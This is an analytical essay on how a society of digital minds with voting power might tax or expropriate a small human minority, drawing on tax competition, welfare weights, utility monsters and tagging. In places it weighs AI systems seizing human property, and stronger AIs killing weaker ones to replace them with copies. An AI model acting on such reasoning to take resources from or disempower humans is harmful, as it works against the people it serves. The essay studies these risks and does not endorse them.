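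Assadi thinks the threat to other owners would remain even if humans did no work and lived entirely on property. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, instead argues that contract and property rights would keep the peace by letting humans and AI systems trade to their mutual benefit. Assadi reads this argument as assuming that AI systems will want to buy human labour.

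Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objects that AI systems could deny secure property only to those who are useless. Secure property encourages people to produce things, but humans in this scenario produce nothing, so little is lost by excluding them. An AI system that still does useful work would have no reason to think it would lose its own property.

Assadi replies that today's useful systems will become obsolete too. Suppose the weakest of three kinds of AI still earns wages. When better models replace it, it will own savings and do no work, like the humans. A rule that takes property from those who have stopped being useful would threaten every mind that expects to be overtaken. It would also threaten any that hope to retire, although Assadi does not want to rely on AI systems wanting to retire.

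Filan thinks continued obsolescence is plausible but points out that the argument depends on it, and AI systems might avoid it through upgrades. Assadi asks why humans could not also be upgraded. Filan answers that engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, whereas the human brain did not evolve that way. If Filan is right, the minds with the most political power might also have the least reason to fear the precedent.

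They also discuss a case where the most capable AI systems do 60 percent of the work and know they will never be obsolete, while weaker ones do the rest. If the strongest took human property, the weaker ones might refuse to work at their old wages. Filan suggests that the strongest could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same machines. Assadi replies that the weaker ones could destroy their machines first. He adds that the economy may always need small, cheap systems for simple jobs, so the strongest would have to build replacements and persuade them to work too.

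Filan's most telling comparison is with farm animals. If people feared setting a bad example for future AI, they would presumably stop killing pigs, and most have not. Assadi answers that most people have never considered the idea, whereas AI systems will know from the start that better ones are coming, and that animals do not take part in any system of mutual restraint. But people who work on AI risk have certainly considered it, and Filan believes most of them still eat meat. Fear of setting a precedent seems to be a weak motive when the immediate benefit is large and the precedent's effect on later behavior is uncertain.

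The online debate about "radical Georgist" AI systems reached a similar disagreement. The participant who raised the land tax compared humans with retired people. The young could vote to take everything the old own, but they expect to grow old, they care about their parents, and they would struggle to organise against people who already hold so much power. He thought that only the last obstacle might apply to AI systems, and that much smarter minds would soon overcome it. Another participant answered that any group that took others' property could later lose its own in the same way. He argued that secure property is an equilibrium, a state that nobody gains by leaving, if nobody can be sure who will have power later and the players either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. The first participant asked how large the gains or the dislike of risk had to be.

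The second condition is essential. Suppose legislators regularly tax obsolete digital minds and use the money to cut taxes on working ones. A mind that is working for part of its existence and obsolete for the rest gets back roughly what it pays. It has a reason to object only if it dislikes the risk of paying at a bad time, or if the taxes discourage enough saving to make everyone poorer.

### Total seizure and a small tax

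A rough calculation suggests how large that discouragement would have to be. Suppose humans own 1.4 of every 100 units of wealth, digital minds own the rest, and all wealth earns 5 percent. Suppose also that a 1 percent fall in the expected return makes digital minds hold 1 percent less capital in the long run. After seeing what legislators do to humans, digital savers believe that there is a 1 percent chance each year of the same thing happening to them. The last column of the table is the total deadweight loss from lower digital saving, counting all future years and discounting them at 5 percent. (All the assumptions are invented.)

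| Taken from humans | Amount | Return digital savers expect | Loss from lower digital saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.4 | 3.95% | 2.2 |
| 30 percent | 0.42 | 4.69% | 0.20 |
| 3 percent | 0.042 | 4.97% | 0.002 |

If legislators take all human wealth, digital minds as a group lose more than they gain. With a 30 percent levy, they gain about twice as much as they lose, and with a 3 percent levy, about twenty times as much. Revenue is proportional to the tax rate, but the loss grows with the square of the rate, so fear of setting a precedent is a much weaker deterrent against small taxes than against total seizure.

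Legislators who care only about waste would be more cautious than greedy ones. They wouldn't count the 0.42 that the 30 percent levy takes from humans as a gain, since the money only changes hands. The only benefit to them is the waste avoided by raising less money elsewhere. If their other taxes waste 20 for every 100 raised, the 30 percent levy avoids waste of 0.084 but causes a loss of 0.20, so they should reject it. The 3 percent levy avoids waste of about 0.008 and causes a loss of 0.002, so they should accept it.

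These results depend heavily on what digital savers believe. If they see only a 0.1 percent chance each year that the same will happen to them, every loss in the table is a hundred times smaller, and even total seizure yields a net gain. Legislators can influence that belief through the wording of the law. A tax on owners who do no work would worry any digital mind that might become obsolete. A tax on biological owners can never apply to a digital mind, so to feel threatened, digital savers would have to infer that a legislature willing to single out one group might later single out another. Assadi accepts that property rights reserved for AI systems are a possible alternative to the existing ones. He doubts that AI systems would naturally unite against humans, and he thinks giving them rights makes such an alliance less likely.

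Assadi's own historical examples also suggest that fear of setting a precedent does not stop the powerful from taking part of what others own. In the AXRP interview, he recounts that after conquering China, the Mongols planned to kill the inhabitants and turn the land into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and tax them instead. Assadi also describes Thomas Jefferson's policy of pressing Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs much less land, and to give up most of their territory in semi-coerced sales. He calls this policy economically rational, though he does not claim it was just. When Filan asks whether something similar could happen to humans, Assadi says that some people will probably lose property in future wars and revolutions, but he considers this very different from extinction.

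Ordinary taxation is milder still. Assadi describes property rights in the Nordic countries as extremely secure, yet Norway taxes wealth every year. Some rich owners have left, but investors there evidently do not see a tax with published rates and a right of appeal as the beginning of confiscation. Keen's warning applies more to surprise levies than to taxes of this kind. Digital legislators who wanted human wealth without alarming digital savers would therefore do better to announce a modest yearly tax than to impose one large levy. A yearly tax of 3 percent would take about 31 percent of a fortune over twelve years, ignoring growth. But human owners would expect each payment and could reduce or move their wealth in response, so the tax would lack the apparent efficiency of a surprise levy.

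## Does competition between jurisdictions shift taxes onto those who cannot leave?

A legislature that taxes wealth every year has to consider whether that wealth will move elsewhere. Governments often keep taxes low on whatever can move because they fear losing it to one another. Economists call this tax competition. If digital minds and their capital can leave but humans cannot, taxes on humans could rise even if legislators have nothing against humans.

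### What a small city loses by taxing capital

The standard argument assumes a place too small to affect the return investors earn elsewhere. Suppose one person owns all the land in a city, the amount of land is fixed, and investors can bring in capital, such as machines. The last unit of capital in the city produces 0.15 minus 0.001 times the number of units there, and capital earns 0.05 everywhere else. Investors therefore bring in 100 units. Most units produce more than 0.05, but investors compete for sites, so the excess goes to the landowner as rent. This excess falls from 0.10 on the first unit to nothing on the hundredth, so she receives 5.00 in total.

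Now the city taxes capital at 0.01 per unit. Investors need 0.06 before tax to match what they can get elsewhere, so 10 units leave. The city collects 0.90 from the 90 units that stay. The landowner's rent falls by 0.95 to 4.05, while the investors, who pay the tax, lose nothing.

| | No tax | Capital taxed at 0.01 | Landowner taxed directly | Capital taxed at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of capital in the city | 100 | 90 | 100 | 50 |
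| Revenue | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| Landowner keeps | 5.00 | 4.05 | 4.10 | 1.25 |
| Investors keep per unit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the city needs to raise 0.90, the landowner should ask it to tax her directly. She would lose 0.90 instead of 0.95, because no machines would leave.

Gordon (1985), in *Taxation of Investment and Savings in a World Economy*, proved a version of this in which labour takes the place of land. He found that a small country that can tax both wages and corporate profits should set the corporate tax at zero, whatever other countries do, because workers end up paying for either tax and the corporate tax also drives out investment. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, reached a similar result for local governments. A town that was free to choose would not tax capital and would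 pay for its services with a head tax (poll tax).

Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model is less ominous for humans than it sounds. Its residents are all identical and own equal shares of the land, so a head tax takes nothing from one group to spare another. The model also assumes that residents don't move, which the economist Brueckner describes as standard in models of tax competition, but most residents of a city of digital minds could leave.

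Even so, competition would not necessarily reduce their taxes to zero. If every city has to charge each digital mind 5 a year to cover the cost of power lines, policing and courts, a mind gains nothing by leaving a city that charges 5, but it would leave one that charges 8. Competition therefore pushes taxes on mobile residents down towards the cost of serving them. Somebody else has to pay for spending that does not benefit mobile residents, such as interest on old debts or support for the poor.

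### Humans as landowners, shareholders and residents

In Gordon's model, a tax on capital leaves workers with fewer machines, which lowers their wages. Humans in Hanson's scenario have no wages, so they cannot bear the tax this way. They would instead bear part of it in proportion to the land they own in the taxing city.

A human who holds shares in companies all over the world, by contrast, owns mobile capital, like the investors in the example. If her city taxes machines, the companies put their machines elsewhere and her dividends hardly change. A tax on residents' investment income would affect her more, because she owes it wherever the companies operate.

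Gordon finds that if a small country can tax the real return on all its residents' assets at a single rate, it should still leave corporate investment untaxed but should tax residents' savings. Residents could avoid the savings tax only by moving abroad.

Suppose a human and a digital mind each earn 60 a year from shares, and their city taxes residents' investment income at 20 percent, so each owes 12. The digital mind can become a resident of a city with no such tax as soon as it finds an available machine there, while the human would have to give up her home. To keep its digital residents, the city may stop taxing their investment income but continue to tax hers. The two portfolios are equally mobile, so the difference in tax would come entirely from how easily their owners can move.

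Tax competition threatens humans more here than in the land example, because it affects property they could otherwise move easily. The threat is smaller where people can easily hide foreign securities, because a tax on savings then just makes them move all their savings abroad (Gordon and Bovenberg 1994, *Why is Capital so Immobile Internationally?*).

### How governments have treated people who can leave

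The best evidence on whether governments behave this way comes from *The Taxing Deed of Globalization* (2019). Egger, Nigai and Strecker used tax calculators to work out what workers at different incomes owed in rich OECD countries, then estimated how greater openness to trade and migration had changed these burdens. Between 1994 and 2007, greater openness lowered the burden on the top 1 percent of earners by 0.59 to 1.45 percentage points. It raised the burden on the median earner by only 0.03 to 0.05 points, according to a summary of the research for LSE. The summary's explanation is that firms and highly paid people can move, while people in the middle often have skills that are worth less abroad or cannot afford to relocate.

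The direction of the effect fits the theory, but the extra tax on people who stayed was only 0.05 percentage points, or 20 a year on an income of 40,000. Before 1994, openness made taxes on high earners relatively heavier, so mobility does not always shift taxes onto those who stay.

The small increase for the median earner makes sense when the people who stay are numerous. If the top 1 percent earn a tenth of all wages, the government can make up for a one-point cut in their rate by raising everyone else's by about 0.11 points. But if humans owned only 1.4 percent of all wealth, making up for a one-point cut in a wealth tax on digital minds would mean raising the human rate by about 70 points. A second cut would push the human rate above 100 percent, so a government under pressure from tax competition would soon have to reduce its spending or find something else to tax.

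Some governments openly offer better tax terms to people who can choose where to live. Denmark has a flat tax for highly paid foreigners. Italy goes further and lets wealthy newcomers pay a fixed yearly sum on all their foreign income, however large. It set the sum at 100,000 euros in 2017 and doubled it in 2024. Lifelong residents cannot use the scheme. Digital legislators could pass a similar law for "new residents" without mentioning humans, and most of those who qualified would be digital minds.

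Governments compete for buildings and equipment too. Wilson, in *Theories of Tax Competition*, recalls the large subsidies that American states and towns offered car companies to attract their plants. More recently, many states have exempted data centre equipment from sales tax. The hardware that would run digital minds is hard to move once installed, so its owners ask for the exemption before they build, when they can still choose among many sites. If the hardware needs replacing every few years, they can ask again each time.

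The theory still predicts much lower taxes on capital than most countries have. Gordon and Bovenberg call this a puzzle and describe evidence that capital moves less than economists usually assume. When people in a country save more, investment there rises almost one for one, whereas freely moving savings would spread across the world. They think the best explanation is that foreigners know less about local firms. A foreign investor can hire a local expert, but she cannot easily tell whether he is honest, and he may help local sellers overcharge her. They cite studies in which foreign buyers of listed American companies paid higher premiums than domestic buyers, and foreign-owned subsidiaries in the United States reported much lower returns.

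Their model does not explain why capital taxes survive, as they admit. It even implies that a country that imports capital should subsidise foreigners who buy its firms, which rich countries hardly ever do. But the model does suggest that digital investors might be more mobile than human ones have been. A digital mind could send a copy of itself to live in another country and learn the local business, and it would have better reasons to trust that copy than to trust a hired expert. Capital that stays at home today because its owners lack information could then respond much more strongly to taxes.

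### Exit gives people a say

Mobility may also affect what a government does with its money. *Globalization and factor income taxation*, a summary of research on trade and taxes, cites 1985 work by the political scientist Robert Bates, among others, for the idea that openness pushes taxes from mobile to immobile factors. That year Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien described rulers who must bargain for revenue. Owners who can move or hide their property will pay more readily if they like what the ruler does, so the ruler has more reason to consult them than to consult owners who cannot move and must pay either way.

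Suppose a king can spend his revenue on a harbour, which merchants want, or on a border war, which landowners want. Landowners will pay him 10 either way. Merchants will pay 10 if he builds the harbour, but if he goes to war, most of them will leave and the rest will pay 4. He builds the harbour because it brings him 20 rather than 14, even though landowners pay as much as merchants do. Humans who could not leave would be in the landowners' position, and as a minority of voters they could not use elections to make up for their lack of influence.

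People can also put pressure on a government without leaving. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, discuss giving every citizen some productive equipment that its owner could switch off. People could then withdraw their machines as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. This would help humans only while they owned enough machines for a shutdown to matter. Trammell and Ho also note that rich countries make large transfers to elderly and disabled people whose labour brings in little. Many of those people could not easily emigrate, so bargaining over revenue does not explain everything governments do.

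### Why a captive taxpayer might want a wasteful tax

The landowner in the small city preferred a direct tax because the city needed only 0.90. *The Power to Tax* (1980), by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, assumes a less trustworthy government that collects as much as the constitution allows and spends much of it on its own purposes.

Such a government would take all 5.00 of the landowner's rent if it could tax her directly. If it could tax only capital, it would stop at a rate of 0.05, because a higher rate would drive out so much capital that revenue fell. It would collect 2.50, leave her with 1.25, and waste the remaining 1.25, but she would still be better off than under the direct tax. Brennan and Buchanan concluded that citizens who expect a government of this kind should confine it to tax bases they can partly escape.

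This reverses Ramsey's advice because Ramsey took the amount of revenue as fixed. A tax that people cannot avoid raises a given sum with the least distortion, but it also removes a limit on how much a government can take. Humans would have good reason to resist an "efficient" tax on themselves unless something else limited the total.

A rule that everyone must pay the same rate could provide such a limit, since digital minds' ability to leave would then protect humans too. The protection would be strongest when humans owned only a small share of the tax base. In the two-base example, each percentage point of tax shrinks the digital base by 2 percent. Suppose humans cannot respond at all. If the human base is 2 and the digital base is 198, a uniform rate of about 25 percent raises the most revenue, roughly 25. Taxing everyone at 100 percent would drive out every digital mind and raise only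 2 from the humans. But if the two bases are 100 each, a 100 percent rate raises 100 from the humans alone, which is more than the government could raise at any rate that kept some digital minds.

### When jurisdictions are large or act together

Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities, and a city that holds a large part of the world's capital is not a small open economy. Suppose there are only two cities, each like the one in the table, with 200 units of capital between them. If one city taxes capital at 0.01, only 5 units move this time, because their arrival lowers the return in the other city. Investors end up with 0.045 per unit in both cities. The taxing city collects 0.95, but its landowner loses only about 0.49. She now prefers the capital tax to a direct tax that raises the same amount, since investors pay much of it.

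*Taxation of Asset Income in the Presence of a World Securities Market* (Gordon and Varian, 1986) models large countries as having this kind of influence, since their policies change the prices of securities everywhere. Even small countries can affect the prices of the risky securities issued on their own territory. The result that a government should never tax mobile capital is therefore least reliable for the places where most digital minds would probably live.

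If every city taxes capital at the same rate, investors save nothing by moving it. Zodrow and Mieszkowski show that the owners of capital then bear the whole tax, provided the total stock of capital is fixed. In the example, each city keeps its 100 units and collects 1.00, investors keep 0.04 per unit, and landowners lose nothing.

Without an agreement, each city still risks losing capital if it raises its tax rate alone. Suppose they all charge 0.02. If one city raises its rate slightly, each extra unit of revenue costs its landowners 1.25, so it will reject a school that residents value at 1.2 times its cost. If all the cities raised their rates together, the school would be worth building. Wilson (1986), in *A theory of interregional tax competition*, also models local governments that compete for capital by holding down both property taxes and spending. Tax competition thus involves poor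 public services as well as high taxes on people who stay.

A single federation of digital minds would remove this problem, along with the argument that humans must pay more because digital minds can leave. Some evidence suggests that a higher level of government has this effect. In the LSE summary, Egger and colleagues report that movement between American states reduced the relative tax burden on top earners, but by less once they counted federal as well as state taxes.

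Humans would gain from a federation if the law allowed separate rates, because it could tax digital minds without losing them. If the law already required equal rates, the ability of digital minds to leave would keep everyone's taxes down, and a federation would remove that protection.

### Do agreements between governments last?

Governments can agree not to undercut one another's taxes without forming a federation. Benson (1990) compares them to firms that would like to form a cartel. Governments have similar incentives to collude, but the costs of doing so usually prevent it.

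*Do we need a global tax to stop rising inequality?* (Crooked Timber, 2015) is more hopeful. It argues that events have refuted the objection that some places would probably refuse to join an international effort against tax evasion because being a tax haven is so profitable. Switzerland is the best-known case. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) attributes the end of Swiss banking secrecy to a 2010 American law that threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States if they did not report their American customers. But that law dealt only with reporting, and a country can report every foreign account and still not tax its own residents.

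The global minimum tax is a harder test because it concerns tax rates. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each place where they operate. *The Mirage of Mobile Capital* (2023) describes the plan's declared aim as substantially reducing tax competition. Many governments have since put the plan into law. In June 2025, however, after the United States threatened to retaliate, the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other countries top up a company's tax on profits earned elsewhere. The agreement has survived, but the United States had enough economic power to obtain special terms.

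*The Mirage of Mobile Capital* also argues that capital mobility may matter far less for international taxation than most scholars believe, partly because intangible assets are making multinationals' capital less mobile. If this is true, and remains true for firms run by digital minds, tax competition would be a weaker reason to tax humans than the simple model implies.

### Mobile capital after full automation

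Trammell and Patel expect the opposite. Their essay is about inequality among humans once machines can do all the work. It does not consider digital voters, but its argument about capital applies here too. They give three reasons why automation would make capital more mobile.

Faster growth lets capital move more quickly through new investment, as in the earlier example of a city that attracted no new machines. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax, and she responds by putting all her returns into the other. At a return of 5 percent, it takes her about a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other. At 100 percent, it takes less than a year. Faster depreciation has a similar effect. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics processors used for AI lose 30 percent of their value each year, compared with an old rule of thumb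 of 5 to 10 percent for capital in general.

Another reason is that factories today need workers, and skilled workers live in particular places, while automated factories could go almost anywhere. Finally, new technology might let capital operate in international waters or in space, outside every country's jurisdiction.

Trammell and Patel think the same changes would make agreements harder to enforce. Tax havens are economically small today because their populations are small, so larger countries can punish them at little cost. With full automation, a haven could grow as fast as it attracted capital. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the world's capital and quadruples it every year, while capital elsewhere only doubles. In the seventh year it would overtake the rest of the world combined. By then, the countries that had planned to sanction it might have reason to fear it. Their main hope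 is that advanced AI will also make it easier to detect cheating and to commit to punishing it.

If capital is this mobile, governments have a stronger reason to tax land and natural resources, which cannot leave. But Trammell and Patel point out that only about 5 percent of the world's income goes to natural resources, so taxing that income could raise no more than that. In the United States, taxes bring in roughly a quarter of output. The resource share might rise towards 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world, but Trammell and Patel think it could stay low for a long time.

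Their 5 percent leaves out most of the value of urban land, which comes from being near other people. Governments can tax some of that value because a whole city can't easily move at once. Digital minds might also want to be close together, since signals take longer to travel between distant machines. If each mind gained 10 a year from being near the others, a city could charge each one almost 10 a year more than rival cities do before any mind would leave on its own. But a million copies of one mind might agree to leave together much more easily than a million humans would, and the city could then charge very little extra.

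A government could also own capital instead of taxing it. Trammell and Ho observe that a state can tax only the firms in its jurisdiction, but a state that owns shares receives dividends wherever the firms go. In the two-base example, the government needs 21 a year. A public fund with 420 in shares returning 5 percent would provide that without any taxes. Being unable to leave would then not expose humans to heavier taxes, provided that the government had not started the fund by taking their shares.

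## What changes when legislators give weight to the people they tax?

In most of the calculations so far, legislators treat a unit of money taken from a human as fully offset by a unit left with a digital mind. If they cared about the people they taxed, they would also consider how much good the money did each of them. Economists express this as a welfare weight, the value a legislator puts on one more unit of money for a given person, relative to one more unit of public revenue. A weight of 0.4 for a human landowner means legislators think a unit does 40% as much good in her hands as in the budget, while a weight of 1.2 means they would rather she kept it.

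### Ramsey's rule with many kinds of people

Diamond (1975), in *A many-person Ramsey tax rule*, added such weights to Ramsey's problem. Ramsey's taxes reduce the quantity of every good by the same proportion, while Diamond's reduce it more for goods that people with low weights buy and less for goods that people with high weights buy. Scheuer and Werning (2018), in *Mirrlees meets Diamond-Mirrlees*, explain that for each good, the deadweight loss from the last dollar of revenue should balance the benefit of taking that dollar from the people who buy the good. If legislators do not care who pays, they should equalise that loss across all goods, as Ramsey did.

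Giving weight to the people taxed often conflicts with the inverse-elasticity rule. Demand for food is inelastic, which favours a high tax on it, but if the buyers are poor, their high weights favour a low one.

For a single tax base, such as human wealth, the trade-off comes down to a short formula. Suppose the government raises the rate *t* slightly, so that taxpayers would pay 1 more if nobody reacted. Legislators count the 1 as a gain and subtract *g*, the average weight of the people who pay it. The base also shrinks a little, which costs the government *e* × *t* / (1 − *t*) in revenue. Here *e* is the percentage by which the base changes when the share that owners keep changes by 1 percent. (At low rates, this is almost the same as the *e* in the two-base example.) The best rate is the one at which the net gain equals the loss:

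*t* / (1 − *t*) = (1 − *g*) / *e*.

| Average weight *g* | Human rate if *e* is 0.1 | Digital rate if *e* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.05 | Subsidy of 100% | Subsidy of 3% |

If legislators give humans no weight, they choose 91 percent, the rate that raises the most revenue. At a weight of 1 they do not tax humans, and slightly above 1 they pay a subsidy that doubles human income. When elasticity is low, neither heavy taxes nor large subsidies change behaviour much, so the low elasticity of the human base magnifies the effect of the weight legislators give humans. At a weight of 1.1 the formula sets no limit on the subsidy. In reality the weight would fall as humans became richer, and the subsidy would stop growing.

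The human column uses the original guess of 0.1 for the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, which fits the studies of wealth taxes better, the human rate is 50 percent at a weight of 0 and 9 percent at a weight of 0.9. The digital column is even rougher. Scheuer and Werning show that an exact inverse-elasticity rule is rare, and that it fails when people decide whether to work at all as well as how much. For digital minds, the response to a tax would mostly be a change in how many work at all, because their owners or creators would decide whether to run another copy.

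### How much more must a human count?

Welfare weights are measured relative to the value of public revenue, so everyone's weight falls when the government is short of money. The next table therefore fixes revenue at 21 and varies only how legislators compare the two groups. It uses the earlier two-base example, where each base is worth 100 before tax and the elasticities are 0.1 and 2. It applies the formula to both bases and allows for how much each shrinks when taxed.

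| Value of a unit for a human, compared with a digital mind | Human rate | Digital rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 74% | Subsidy of 27% |
| The same | 20% | 1% |
| 35 percent more | 12% | 12% |
| Twice as much | 8% | 20% |

When legislators value both groups' money equally, the rates are close to those of the inverse-elasticity rule. The two rates are equal if legislators value a unit of money for a human about 35 percent more than one for a digital mind, or about 21 percent more if the human elasticity is 1. If they value a unit for a human only half as much as one for a digital mind, they tax humans at 74 percent and spend about two thirds of the proceeds on subsidies for digital minds, even though the government needs only 21 units for itself.

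A difference of 35 percent is small by the standards of this literature. Stiglitz reports that economists who study optimal taxes broadly agree that when a person's income rises by 1 percent, the value to her of one more unit of income falls by 1 to 2 percent. At the lower figure, a human with three quarters of a digital mind's income would have a weight about a third higher than the digital mind's.

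### Rich rentiers or a poor minority

If humans are rich and most digital minds earn little more than their running costs, as Hanson's scenario allows, concern for everyone's welfare also leads to taxes on humans. Suppose 100 humans spend 60 a year each, 900 digital minds spend 20 each, and an extra unit does the same good for anyone at the same level of spending. Under the consensus Stiglitz describes, that unit is worth between three and nine times as much to a digital mind as to a human. If taxes caused no waste, legislators would redistribute until everyone spent 24, taking 36 from each human, or 60 percent of her income. This argument requires no hostility to humans, and their elasticity matters only because a low one reduces the waste from taxing them.

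If the humans spend 10 each and the digital minds 60, the same legislators would equalise spending at 55, with each digital mind paying 5 and each human receiving 45. Supporting the humans costs each digital mind little because there are so few humans. For the same reason, taking 36 from each human in the first case gave each digital mind only 4.

That gain of 4 might not last if digital minds used it to make more copies of themselves, as they could with the land dividend. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such growth would make claims on transfers "effectively insatiable". Legislators who gave equal weight to every mind would then keep taxing humans without making the average digital mind any richer. To avoid this, they might follow Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion and require anyone who creates a new mind to post a bond large enough to meet its needs.

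Humans would also differ in wealth, so the weights would affect a wealth tax and a poll tax differently. Suppose one human owns 91 units of wealth and nine others own 1 each. Legislators give the rich one a weight of 0.2 and the others a weight of 2. A wealth tax takes most of its money from the rich owner, so the units it collects have an average weight of about 0.36. A poll tax takes the same amount from everyone, so the average weight is 1.82. With an elasticity of 0.1, the formula puts the wealth tax at about 86 percent. But the poll tax should be negative, meaning a payment to every human, because each unit paid out this way does more good than a unit in the budget.

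The period over which legislators compare incomes also matters. Scheuer and Werning point out that welfare weights should depend on lifetime earnings, which are less unequal than yearly earnings and so justify less redistribution. A human who lives on savings from forty years of work may look idle and rich beside a digital worker this year, but much less so over her whole life. Short-lived copies would look poorer when incomes are compared over a lifetime. A firm might run a copy for a month and then replace it with a newer version, so the copy's lifetime income would be tiny. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that minds that could live long but die young may have an especially strong claim to resources.

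### Minds that gain more from each unit

The figure of 1 to 2 percent assumes that people have the same tastes. Stiglitz notes that without this assumption, economists have no easy way to compare one person's gain with another's. In practice, they treat two people on the same income as equally well off at current prices. This is questionable even for two humans if one is ill, and much more so for a human and a digital mind, since 60 a year buys them very different lives.

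Shulman and Bostrom think the difference could be enormous. They use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined "utility monsters" that gain more from every sacrifice than others lose. He used them to object to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might come to resemble utility monsters. The simplest is by needing fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of digital life for each month of human life.

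Legislators who counted every month of life equally would give a human less than 1 percent of the weight they gave a digital mind. Under the formula, they would then tax human wealth at close to 91 percent, and only the loss of revenue would keep them from going higher. If nobody could avoid the tax, they would set the rate at 100 percent. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism, if everyone complied with it, would require transferring all resources to super-beneficiaries and letting humanity perish once humans were no longer useful.

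Several of the nine ways are less relevant to taxes than they appear, because a tax formula depends on the gain from one more unit of money, and a mind can be very well off without gaining anything from more money. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. It already has everything it wants, so a tax cut would do it no good. Money would help only by paying for more such minds, and legislators would count that as a benefit only if they believed that creating satisfied minds is as good as helping existing ones, which many people doubt. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", but they think most people would reject a strict version of it because it would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change.

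A digital mind can use extra money to live more subjective years, even if no new minds are created. If it rents twice as much hardware, it can run about twice as fast and so live about twice as many subjective years in one calendar year. This holds until it approaches the limits of the technology. If a subjective year is worth the same at any speed, each extra unit of money does a rich digital mind almost as much good as a poor one. The usual reason for taxing the rich would then hardly apply to digital minds. Legislators who cared equally about everyone might tax a wealthy human to give the money to a digital mind that was already wealthier.

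Comparing the strength of different people's desires is harder still. A person's choices show that she wants a house more than a boat, but not that she wants the house more than someone else does. Some methods solve this by giving every mind's desires the same total weight, so that a mind gains no advantage from having stronger desires. Shulman and Bostrom object that under these methods a digital thermostat might count for as much as a complex mind. In this society digital legislators would choose the method, and their choice would largely determine the tax rates.

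Other objections concern rights and loyalties. Many moral theories hold that giving away one's own property is generous but giving away someone else's is wrong, however much the recipient would gain. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that two beings with the same moral status need not receive the same treatment, and mention promises and special ties, such as those between parents and children, as possible reasons for the difference. If digital minds had promised humans security in return for the capital that built them, they would have a reason to keep that promise even if breaking it would raise total welfare.

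Special ties are a less reliable defence. Shulman and Bostrom discuss whether humans might favour their own species over digital minds, much as states today are more generous to citizens than to poorer foreigners. A digital majority could use the same reasoning to favour digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom also consider contractarian theories, which base people's claims on what they could get by bargaining, and warn that such theories come close to "might makes right". These theories protect humans while they hold power, but would give little protection to a minority that owns 1 percent of everything and does no work.

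Humans may get more protection from how little others would lose by leaving them alone. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. For someone who cares only about total welfare, the second plan is about 99.99 percent as good as the first. Humans might think it more than 90 percent as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Legislators unsure which moral theory was right would therefore give up very little by choosing the second plan.

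How much protection this gives depends on the size of the share. Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares, and think the case for the larger ones is weaker. One is a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person, which for eight billion people adds up to about 0.0008 percent. Another is that humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10 percent. In the earlier illustration, humans own 1.4 percent of all wealth after a year. Legislators could still tax away nearly all of that under the first minimum, but under the second they would have to increase humans' share about sevenfold.

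### Being biological as a tag

Legislators might also use a person's biology as evidence of something they cannot observe. Economists call it tagging when taxes or transfers depend on a fixed, observable trait. George Akerlof introduced the idea in 1978 as a way to identify people who deserve special support. If disabled people tend to be poor, for example, the government can pay them a benefit without also paying everyone who chooses to work less.

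In *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, Mankiw and Weinzierl (2009) applied this reasoning to a trait that no government uses to set taxes. They divided 1,738 white American men in their thirties into short (under 70 inches), medium and tall (over 72 inches) groups. The tall men earned an average of $17.28 an hour and the short men $14.84. Mankiw and Weinzierl then calculated the taxes that would maximise total well-being if the government could see each man's income and height but not his ability.

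Under the height tax in Mankiw and Weinzierl's main result, tall men pay an average of 7.1 percent of their income and medium men 3.8 percent, while short men receive a transfer worth more than 13 percent of theirs. A tall man with an income of $50,000 pays about $4,500 more than a short man with the same income. The tax raises well-being by the equivalent of 0.19 percent of national income, or about $24 billion in 2008. Nearly all of this gain depends on making some people worse off to help others. When Mankiw and Weinzierl looked for a height tax that harmed nobody, they found one that moved only a few dollars per person a year.

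For anyone who does not want to become an emulation, being biological is at least as hard to change as being tall. Legislators can therefore tax or subsidise the trait without much waste, but this does not determine which they should do. The argument for taxing tall people is that they earn more. If biological people earned less, the same reasoning would favour a subsidy.

When Mankiw and Weinzierl raised the elasticity of labour supply from 0.5 to 3, the average transfer to short men grew from about 13 to about 32 percent of their income. Income taxes become more wasteful as people respond to them more, so the government relies more on the tag. Digital minds' high elasticity would similarly make legislators rely more on the distinction between biological and digital people, but it would not determine which group should pay.

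Stiglitz points out that a trait is not a useful basis for taxation if a more convenient variable already contains all the relevant information. If legislators can see what everyone owns, they can tax wealth directly, and the tag matters only for what it reveals about people with the same wealth. The tag would therefore not work against humans just because they were richer than digital minds.

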